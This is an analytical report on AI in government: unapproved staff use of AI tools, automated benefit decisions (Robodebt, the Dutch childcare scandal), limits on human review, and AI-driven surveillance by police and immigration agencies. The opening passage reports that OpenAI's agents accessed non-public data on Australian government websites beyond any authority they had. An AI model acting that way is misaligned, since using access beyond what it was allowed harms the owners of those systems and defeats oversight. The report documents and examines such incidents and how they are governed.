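Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations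 worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when an agent got into another system in New South Wales, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. Both companies based their accounts on reviews of their own records.

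In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and promised a new AI safety regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes wording that says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, although some headlines announced that companies would have to report such incidents. The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). If a 15-day limit had applied in Australia and covered this incident, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks.

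The harm in this case was small. Services Australia didn't adopt anything, the agent had access but no authority, and no official relied on its work. Still, the incident shows that an institution's purchasing rules don't determine which AI systems operate on its computers. Agents that look for information online will keep coming across old government websites, and they may be able to get into the least secure ones.

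Staff can also give an agent access that their institution never approved. Rowe reports that in a survey of 2,000 British and American respondents for the security company BlackFog, about half of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. An agent connected this way may work through the employee's account, so the system's records may show only the employee. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that they understand unapproved agents to be now in use inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge, but they give no figure.

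### Influence without authority

No other route is faster, since an employee can start using a product the day it comes out. Whether that matters depends on how much weight one gives to formal authority. A public chatbot can't approve a claim or sign a ruling, and it usually has access only to what someone pastes into it. Unapproved use also doesn't create much lock-in, because an employee with a free account can switch to a competitor in minutes. On this view, unapproved AI use is widespread but has little influence on the institution. The clerical uses that staff report support this view.

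The opposing argument is that secrecy removes the safeguards that come with formal adoption, because US agencies can apply their safeguards for high-impact AI only to uses they know about. If a caseworker privately asks ChatGPT whether a claimant's story is credible and writes up the answer as her own view, nobody can check whose judgement the decision rests on, as Kupor's test requires. A chatbot with no official role could then influence the claim more than an approved tool that recommends an outcome and keeps a record.

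The surveys can't show how often this happens, because they ask about tasks and not about whose judgement prevailed. Monitoring would miss much of it too, since an employer can log traffic on its own network but not on an employee's phone. Bans may also have little support among senior executives. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of the most senior executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, against 37% of administrative staff. Buying an approved chatbot is an obvious response. It gives managers some record of what staff do with AI, but it also makes permanent a practice that staff had already adopted without their approval.

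## Automating administrative decisions

Benefits agencies, tax authorities, licensing offices and immigration services make millions of decisions a year by applying written rules to individual cases. Some of them began using computers for parts of this work in the 1960s, long before chatbots. Automating these decisions is a slower way for AI to enter government than buying an assistant or using one without permission. But it can give software a much larger role, because software can end up deciding who gets paid, even if nobody chose that outcome.

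Suppose a city licenses taxi drivers. It first moves its paper applications into a database. A programmer then adds a score for how likely each application is to contain a problem, so that officers can start with the doubtful ones. A later version turns the score into a recommendation to grant or refuse. Then the software starts filling in the recommended outcome, so an officer can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree. Officers agree almost every time, and the city concludes that it needs fewer of them. The remaining officers have too many cases to do much more than approve the recommendations. The system now in effect decides the applications, although it still formally needs an officer's approval.

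Each step is easy to defend. A backlog hurts applicants, and an officer who overrules the software may well be wrong. But the argument for cutting officers rests on how often they agree with the software, and they agree more often partly because the software has made disagreeing harder.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with the public as street-level bureaucrats. They have a lot of discretion to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended.

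*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this discretion disappeared from the Dutch student grant system. Officials originally knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, but they could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a student after seeing him arrive by car.

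The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, because printed decisions needed fixed categories, which in turn needed fixed questions. By the early 1980s, the computer generated proposed decisions that officials could accept or reject, though in practice they "merely pressed a button". A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person looked at a case only if the student objected. Once students could enter their own data, the office no longer needed most of the clerks.

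In what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, staff handle cases through fixed templates and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases alone, and the remaining staff design the system, help applicants or deal with objections. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases by 2014, and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns.

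Automation has advantages. New parents in the Netherlands usually only have to check a form the computer has already filled in, and decisions don't depend on an official looking out of the window to see who owns a car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions were legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them.

When administrative decisions are automated, the job of interpreting the law passes to the people who turn it into software. The designers of the Dutch student grants system had to decide what the rules on travel expenses meant, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects every case the system handles, while an official's affects only that official's cases. The mistake can also spread to other agencies. For example, the Dutch tax authority's decision sets a person's official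 income, which other agencies use to calculate means-tested benefits.

Officials may keep some discretion even after decisions are automated. Zouridis and colleagues describe research that found this, and note that staff can influence a system's decisions through the data they enter. An auditor who reads only the software's rules would miss this influence.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

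Neither of the two best-known failures of automated administration involved advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model that produced one kind of score.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income would be A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would then count A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits and bill her for money she was entitled to. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which many people who need benefits don't have.

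By Christmas 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, too many for officials to check, according to figures reported by LSJ, an Australian law magazine. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

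People soon noticed the error. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging in many individual appeals, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month that lawyers filed the first class action.

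The Australian government is still paying for the robodebt scheme. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that people of other nationalities got higher risk scores as a result, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. Some had to repay six-figure sums, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. The algorithm's use became public in 2019, and the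 Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

The algorithm did not cause all of this. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother who received her repayment demand in 2012. The tax authority launched the system in 2013, according to a fuller copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, so the model can't have caused her original demand. A risk score is also only a reason to look more closely, but the authority chose to penalise flagged families on suspicion alone.

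These cases show that agencies can keep using a faulty system for years, but we can't infer from them how often a language model would make mistakes in the same job. The Dutch are still arguing about scoring. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### What language models and agents add

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. They expected automation to be easy where a law has an if/then structure and harder where it lists interests an official must weigh. Language models weaken that limit because they can work with ordinary writing.

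A woman applying for food stamps might explain in a letter that her brother sleeps on her sofa most weeks but buys and cooks his own food. Whether he belongs to her household may affect how much she gets. Rule-based software can't use the letter until somebody turns it into a yes or a no. A language model can compare the letter with the policy manual, suggest an answer and draft a request for more information. An AI agent could then send the request, read the reply and update the case.

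Language models could also take over the unusual cases that existing software leaves to staff. In the Dutch child benefit system, civil servants decided the 23% of cases that the computer didn't, because there was a possible fraud risk or because the case involved another country and the database lacked information. Staff who handle such cases are well placed to notice when a rule produces strange results. An agency that gives these cases to AI agents saves on salaries but may lose this early warning of problems with its rules.

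Most systems in use in 2025 and 2026 stop well short of automating administrative decisions. The policy tools from the US Social Security Administration and Code for America only inform staff. Brookings counts 17 uses of AI at Social Security that support public services and benefits processing, about half of the agency's list. However, the list also includes simpler machine learning. The grant checks at the Administration for Children and Families come closer to automating a judgement, since rule-based software could search for forbidden words but would struggle to tell whether a project actually conflicts with a presidential order.

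Australia's aged care system is an example of how little may be left to automate. A program now calculates people's support packages, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). A human still assesses each person and enters the data but can't override the result. The program may well be ordinary rule-based software, but the assessor's remaining job is to turn an older person's circumstances into data, and a language model could plausibly do much of that from a recorded conversation. If the government automated this step too, no official would need to look at a case until somebody appealed.

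Some governments have announced AI ministers or plans for agents across every department, but it's hard to find public evidence of a language model deciding benefit claims alone. If agencies start using one this way, its mistakes may be harder to find than Robodebt's. Robodebt's income averaging made the same error every time, so lawyers could recognise it from one case to the next, but a language model may misread two similar letters in different ways. According to Brookings, administrators can follow a database query step by step, but they may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit.

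### Reviewers without enough time

Agencies usually answer such worries by promising that a person will check the output, but some officials no longer think they can keep that promise. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

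Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency would also need a good risk management framework, a thorough analysis of its networks, an isolated zone separating them from the outside, and staff continuously monitoring the networks and tools. At the conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, instead favoured keeping humans in the loop.

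Rojas's department oversees food stamps, but he was talking about agents and IT in general, not benefit decisions. His safeguards make sense for security, since an agent with few privileges can do less damage if it malfunctions or someone hijacks it. But they wouldn't catch an agent that wrongly refuses a claim it has permission to refuse, so somebody has to look at the claim to find the error.

Cutting staff can leave reviewers too little time to review each case properly. A hypothetical agency handles 100,000 cases a month, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. That requires 20,000 hours of work, or 125 reviewers working 160 hours each. If the agency cuts the team to 40 people, they have 6,400 hours in total, so reviewing every case would leave 3.84 minutes for each.

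Suppose also that the AI gets 5% of cases wrong, or 5,000 a month. A 12-minute review catches 80% of the errors and a hurried one catches 20%. The agency could instead give full reviews to the 32,000 cases it considers riskiest, which contain 60% of the errors.

| Approach | Reviewers | Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every case | 125 | 100,000 | 12 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
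| Hurried review of every case | 40 | 100,000 | 3.84 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Full review of the riskiest cases | 40 | 32,000 | 12 | 2,400 | 2,600 |

After the agency cuts the review team, the hurried reviewers change 1% of the AI's decisions, down from 4%. The AI makes errors at the same rate as before, but four times as many of them reach the public. A manager who sees only the drop from 4% to 1% might conclude that the AI has improved and that the agency can cut the team again.

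In this example, the agency does better if it stops pretending to review everything. But this only works if the risk score picks out the right cases, and the Dutch model shows what can happen when a score picks out the wrong people. The agency can check the score by also reviewing a random sample. Reviewing 2,000 random cases properly would take 400 hours, or two and a half reviewers, and would let the agency estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often reviewers find errors. The other reviewers could still give 30,000 risky cases their full attention. So Rojas may be right that some agencies can't review everything, but they would still need people to look at a decent share of individual decisions.

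### The rules for high-impact uses

US federal rules require agencies to test and review high-impact uses of AI, which is meant to catch the most serious of these problems. Agencies listed 445 such uses for 2025. Brookings found that for more than 85% of the deployed ones, agencies had not provided all the required information about how they manage the risks.

An agency that left a field blank may have run the test and failed to report it, but the public can't tell. The figure also covers any missing item, so it includes agencies that left out one detail as well as those that reported almost nothing. It's still a poor result for the uses that matter most to people's rights and safety.

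Agencies can also avoid the duties by concluding that a use isn't high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that were labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but weren't labeled high-impact in 2025. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses were labeled high-impact in 2025 without having had the earlier label.

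Some of these downgrades may be correct. But under Kupor's test, whether an output is the principal basis for a decision depends on what the reviewers do, and that can change after the agency has chosen the label. In the example above, officials with 12 minutes per case might form their own view, but many would probably rely on the AI if they had under four. The agency could therefore turn an ordinary use into a high-impact one by cutting staff, without changing the software.

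Existing oversight may not detect this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials at six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). The officials described compliance checks that happened when a project started, used a new kind of data, entered a new stage or gained a new feature. A cut in the number of reviewers isn't among these triggers. Few of the officials saw oversight as continuing after approval. Six interviews in one country can't establish how common this is, but the problem is likely to be worse with agents, which can take many consequential actions between formal approvals.

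### Legal limits on handing over decisions

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has long dealt with a similar problem. Legislatures delegate decisions to agencies that know more than the legislators do and may not do what the legislators intended. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how US law handles this. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency must give its true reasons for a decision and can't make up better ones afterwards. People affected by a decision have a right to due process, and courts check whether the agency considered the evidence.

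Caputo offers these doctrines as a model for delegating the governance of AI to AI systems, but several also matter when an agency automates ordinary decisions. The requirement to give true reasons may be the hardest to meet. A language model can write a clear and lawful explanation for almost any outcome, even one that may have little to do with how the outcome was reached. If an official then signs the decision letter after a four-minute review, it's unclear whose reasons the applicant has received.

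In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If an agency builds its reading into software and a court rejects that reading, the agency could have misapplied the law to thousands of people, much as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did with travel expenses.

European law focuses more directly on automation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can argue that a decision wasn't solely automated because an official approved it, but this argument is weaker the less time the official had to consider it.

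Australia has moved more slowly to regulate automated decisions than the scale of Robodebt might suggest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, people affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain in plain language how the system works and publish its rules and algorithms. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It was still consulting on the framework in January 2025, when the Human Technology Institute (2025) made its submission.

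Publishing the rules would have worked well for Robodebt, because anyone who understood casual work could have spotted the flaw in income averaging. Publishing a language model's instructions would reveal less, because its behaviour also depends on its training. An outsider would need to test the system on many cases.

### Are automated decisions easier to inspect?

The best reply to these concerns is that human decisions are often hard to inspect too. Caputo argues that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are. The Dutch cases partly support this. An official who gave girls smaller grants could keep the reason to himself, whereas investigators could find "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among the inputs to the tax authority's model. An auditor can also rerun a system with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, but can't test an official this way because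 the official will remember the first file.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, likewise argue that AI doesn't have to make responsibility disappear, and that if it does, the people who designed the system and the institution around it have made bad choices. They want every system to have a named line of human responsibility, and the staff who work with it to be able to check that it works correctly.

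Caputo (2026) makes a more ambitious case in a later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He thinks government has become too complicated for courts and the public to judge the substance of an agency's decisions easily, so they mostly check whether it followed the right procedure. AI could help them search a large record and find the assumptions behind a decision. Under his proposal, each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, test results and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. An update that changed a system enough to amend the rule it applies would need a new legal process, which would address the problem of suppliers replacing a model inside an approved product.

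This proposal could plausibly make automated decisions more accountable than many human ones, but it doesn't describe current practice. The missing risk information in the federal inventory suggests that many agencies would struggle to keep such a dossier. Schmitz and Bryson also identify a risk that better records wouldn't remove. Officials have different moral views, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. If an agency replaces many officials with similar AI systems, it may carry out policy more effectively but become less able to resist a bad policy.

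Inspection also helps only if somebody acts on the findings. More openness might have helped a lot in the Dutch case, because the model ran for about six years before the public learned of it. But critics and tribunal members had identified the problem with Robodebt long before it ended, and the government continued it. The royal commission recommended a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. That body would probably also need the power to suspend a scheme like Robodebt in order to stop it early.

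## State surveillance and policing

Benefits agencies mostly deal with people who apply to them, while police and immigration officers also look for people who haven't applied for anything and often don't want to be found. They have used software to recognise faces and number plates for years, so much of this work doesn't need advanced AI. General-purpose models matter mainly because they can read surveillance material, and there is far more of it than officers have time to read.

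### From collection to arrest

Suppose police in a country of 10 million people want to find the members of a smuggling network. They collect data, such as camera footage, phone locations and travel bookings. They link the records that belong to the same person, who may appear under three spellings and two addresses. They identify people by putting a name to a face or a number plate. They flag anyone who looks suspicious, such as a man who crosses the border every Tuesday night. An analyst then investigates by reading his file and looking for an innocent explanation, such as a night shift at a hospital on the other side. Finally, officers act by stopping him, arresting him or leaving him alone.

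| Step | What older software does | What still needs people | What a general-purpose model can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records video, plates and phone locations | Installing equipment, getting access to records | Transcribing and translating speech |
| Link | Matches names, birth dates and addresses | Sorting out messy or contradictory records | Extracting names and addresses from ordinary text |
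| Identify | Compares faces, fingerprints and plates with a database | Checking doubtful matches | Little |
| Flag | Scores people or searches for fixed patterns | Choosing the patterns | Searching text by meaning |
| Investigate | Finds and displays records | Reading the file and judging what it means | Reading, summarising and drafting paperwork |
| Act | Sends an alert | Stopping or arresting someone | Little |

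Facial recognition software identifies people well because comparing two faces is a single narrow task that it can repeat millions of times. Investigation is much harder to automate because a single file may contain text messages full of slang, a tax return and a witness statement. A language model can read these together, much as it can compare a benefit claimant's letter with the policy manual.

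### A hundred thousand flags

The shortage of analysts follows from simple arithmetic. Of the 10 million people, 1,000 are smugglers. The police have a detector that is 99% accurate on both groups, so it flags 99% of the smugglers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 true flags

9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 false flags

Only about one in a hundred of the people the detector flags is a smuggler. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to read each file, the 100,980 files take about 50,000 hours, which would keep 26 analysts busy for a year. Police without those analysts have to ignore most of the flags or make the detector stricter, which makes it miss more smugglers. The shortage of analysts also gives innocent people some protection, because police can't examine everyone they can record.

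A language model removes much of that protection. If each file is 30,000 tokens long and the model writes a 1,000-token assessment, each file costs 14 cents to assess at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The whole pile would cost about $14,000, compared with about $2 million for analysts paid $40 an hour. An agent that used 50 times as many tokens would still cost only about $700,000.

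Cheap review can still produce wrong verdicts. Suppose the model clears 95% of the innocent people and keeps 95% of the smugglers. The new list then contains about 940 smugglers and 5,000 innocent people, so about five out of six people on it are innocent. Analysts could now read every remaining file in about 3,000 hours, which is a real improvement if they do it. But if the police use the model's assessment in place of an investigation, officers may visit 5,000 innocent people, with a fluent written account of why each one is a suspect.

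The example also overstates how well the model would do, because it assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, when both work from the same records. If a phone company has attached the wrong name to a number, the detector flags the wrong man and the model then reads somebody else's calls. Police also rarely know how many real targets there are, so they can't easily measure how many they miss. And they may use the savings to expand surveillance rather than improve it, for instance by flagging people for minor offences that were never worth an analyst's time.

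### Face recognition in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and state control concerns earlier AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether face recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest, and whether police purchases help the firms that make it. They searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 face-recognition firms. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. They compared the purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

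Local police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both. Economists therefore also estimated the effect using only unrest predicted from the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little to do with police technology. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

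The study used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. In prefectures where police had one standard deviation more AI, weather that normally encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, possibly because footage is of little use without AI to search it. AI bought by other parts of local government, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect either.

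These results are fairly convincing evidence that AI suppresses unrest, but the estimate of how much is imprecise. News reports also miss some protests, especially in a country with heavy censorship, although the results look similar for more and less sensitive types of unrest. The economists don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

In their data, police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who could analyse its output. Language models could take over part of that desk work, and the government would then depend on even fewer officers who might refuse an order.

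The firms benefited too. Within two years of its first police contract after local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police demand can therefore improve the technology that police later buy and spread it to other countries.

### Who buys surveillance AI

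In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news coverage to identify 1,636 surveillance AI export deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. They compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. Most exporters are much less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than other advanced goods. China is an exception, and the difference between it and the others is about 47 percentage points.

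China's surveillance exports tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, relative to its other advanced exports. US exports show no such tilt. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest. American firms may publicise their sales to autocracies less, but the economists got similar results when they left out the US and compared China only with other exporters.

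Democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. In the same data, mature democracies averaged 18.2 purchases each, compared with 8.5 for the other countries. The mature democracies are richer and buy more of most technologies.

Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, used public sources to check whether each of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. At least 75 did, including 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Face recognition was the most common tool, used in 64 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32, with some countries buying from both.

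*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) raises the count to 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase since 2019 may come from a broader definition, because the update also covers social media monitoring, which the 2019 totals don't list as a category. A bigger limitation is that the index treats a country with one pilot the same as a country that watches an entire region. It also doesn't separate lawful from unlawful use. Feldstein thinks the quality of a country's government is the best guide to whether it will abuse these tools.

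This evidence shows that police in many kinds of countries will buy AI when it suits them, and that political unrest makes police in some countries buy it sooner. But all of it predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how quickly police would adopt a model that reads files.

### US immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), offers some of the clearest examples of newer AI in this process. Its main supplier is Palantir, a data-analysis company it has worked with since 2014. In April 2025, Palantir won a contract worth almost $30 million to build a system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. Jacobs's *The US just got an AI layer for immigration* describes software that matches records belonging to the same person and ranks leads for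 officers. ICE can draw on driving licence records, Social Security data, court and jail systems, utility accounts and location data from phone apps.

A second Palantir tool, ELITE, shows officers where to find people. Internal documents seen by 404 Media, a technology news site, describe a map of possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from records and warrants. ICE also uses commercially available language models to review, sort and translate tips from the public. In both cases, a model reads material that staff would otherwise have to read.

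Other tools are closer to the older software. ICE's "Hurricane Score" predicts whether someone will miss a required check-in. Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers have used since May 2025, compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects* quotes a Minnesota resident whom officers let go after face recognition confirmed that he was a citizen. But Hendrix says 404 Media documented a raid in which the app misidentified a woman twice, and notes that ICE has called the app's results "definitive". An officer who treats them as definitive would rely on the app alone to decide whether someone can leave.

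Matthew Elliston, a senior ICE official, has said that Palantir's technology cut some investigative work from hours to 10 or 15 minutes, and that ICE now locates nearly 80% of its targets, up from about 27%. These are an agency's unverified claims about its own software. Latin Times' *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* reports them via 404 Media and people who heard Elliston speak. If they are roughly right, ICE has greatly reduced its analyst shortage, though much of the gain may come from putting 30 to 40 datasets in one place rather than from language models. The 80% figure also doesn't measure whether officers had good reason to look for the people they found.

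DHS and its critics disagree about how much authority ELITE has. DHS says the tool produces "normalized address data" and isn't a principal basis for decisions with legal effects, so it doesn't count as high-impact or need the heavier safeguards. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites sworn testimony and press reports that officers also use it to find "target rich" areas, where many people might be deportable.

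Kupor's test depends on what actually justified a decision. An address alone rarely justifies an arrest, which supports DHS's position when officers already have a named target and a warrant. But if officers choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many possible targets, and then question whomever they meet, the map is their reason for being there. The same tool could therefore be high-impact in one operation and not in another. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know how accurate ELITE is or how officers learn to use it.

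Outsiders have had little chance to object. According to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), DHS never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and some recruits could use it before passing background checks. DHS did list ELITE in its January 2026 AI inventory, which had more than 200 entries, almost 40% more than six months earlier.

Other federal police also adopted AI faster than they assessed it. The FBI listed 50 uses for 2025, up from 19. Nine were high-impact, including face recognition and vehicle identification. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI hadn't finished the impact assessments required for these nine, which were due by April 2026. The FBI labels some tools that summarise and transcribe as low-impact. That may be right for an interview transcript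 that an agent checks against the recording, but a summary that leaves out a suspect's alibi could matter a great deal.

### Biometric identification in Europe

Biometric identification means recognising someone from their body, for instance from their face, fingerprints or the way they walk. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from doing this remotely and in real time in public places, so they can't normally scan a crowd and compare every face with a watchlist. The act allows three exceptions:

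- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and drug trafficking

A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based only on a live match.

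The act is looser about searches of recorded footage, and the rules for those take effect later. It bans face databases that companies build by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Clearview AI, an ICE contractor, has a database with tens of billions of scraped images, according to Jacobs. The act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. None of this applies to systems that governments use exclusively for national security.

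These limits mainly restrict identification. A language model that summarises a suspect's messages doesn't identify anyone from their body, so the ban on live scanning doesn't apply to it, though other parts of the act may. European police could obey the ban and still automate much of the reading that analysts do.

The ban also depends on governments' willingness to respect it. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament voted to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches.

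Britain isn't bound by the act. Several of its police forces use vans with live face recognition cameras, which compare passing faces with a watchlist, and in August 2025 the government announced ten more vans for seven forces. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force later resumed using it under revised rules.

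*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the British vans with five other systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang have used to combine data about residents and flag people for investigation. The researchers found many of the same features helping authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected significant differences. For example, police used data that other agencies had collected for administration, and staff didn't follow the procedures for human oversight. The comparison is a reason to doubt that democratic government alone makes surveillance safe, but six systems can't show how common these problems are, especially since the researchers had to rely on public information about partly secret programmes.

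### Language models and the Chinese police

China has the data, the cameras and decades of experience with political surveillance, so its police are obvious candidates to adopt language models early. There is less public evidence that they have done so than there is for ICE. In an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk.

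A proposal is not evidence of a working system, and OpenAI can observe only people who use its own products. Chinese police have little need for ChatGPT because Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, which local governments already use in civil administration. If police are also using these models, outsiders may not find out for years.

### Will police adopt advanced AI first?

Police and immigration agencies are better placed than a benefits office to adopt advanced AI. Many already hold large amounts of digital data, which an integrator such as Palantir may have spent years connecting, so they can add a language model to a working system instead of starting with paper files. They also have strong reasons to buy. Chinese police made purchases within about three months of unrest. ICE has a political mandate to deport people and, since 2025, more money than any other US law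 enforcement agency.

Secrecy also makes it easier for agencies to adopt AI surveillance tools. A benefits claimant whom a computer wrongly refuses gets a letter and can appeal, but a person whose file a model wrongly flags may never find out. The people with the most reason to object often have the least power to do so. Many of the people US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) looks for, for example, can't vote. Officials have more power to object but little reason to, because anyone who delays a surveillance tool risks being blamed for the next attack.

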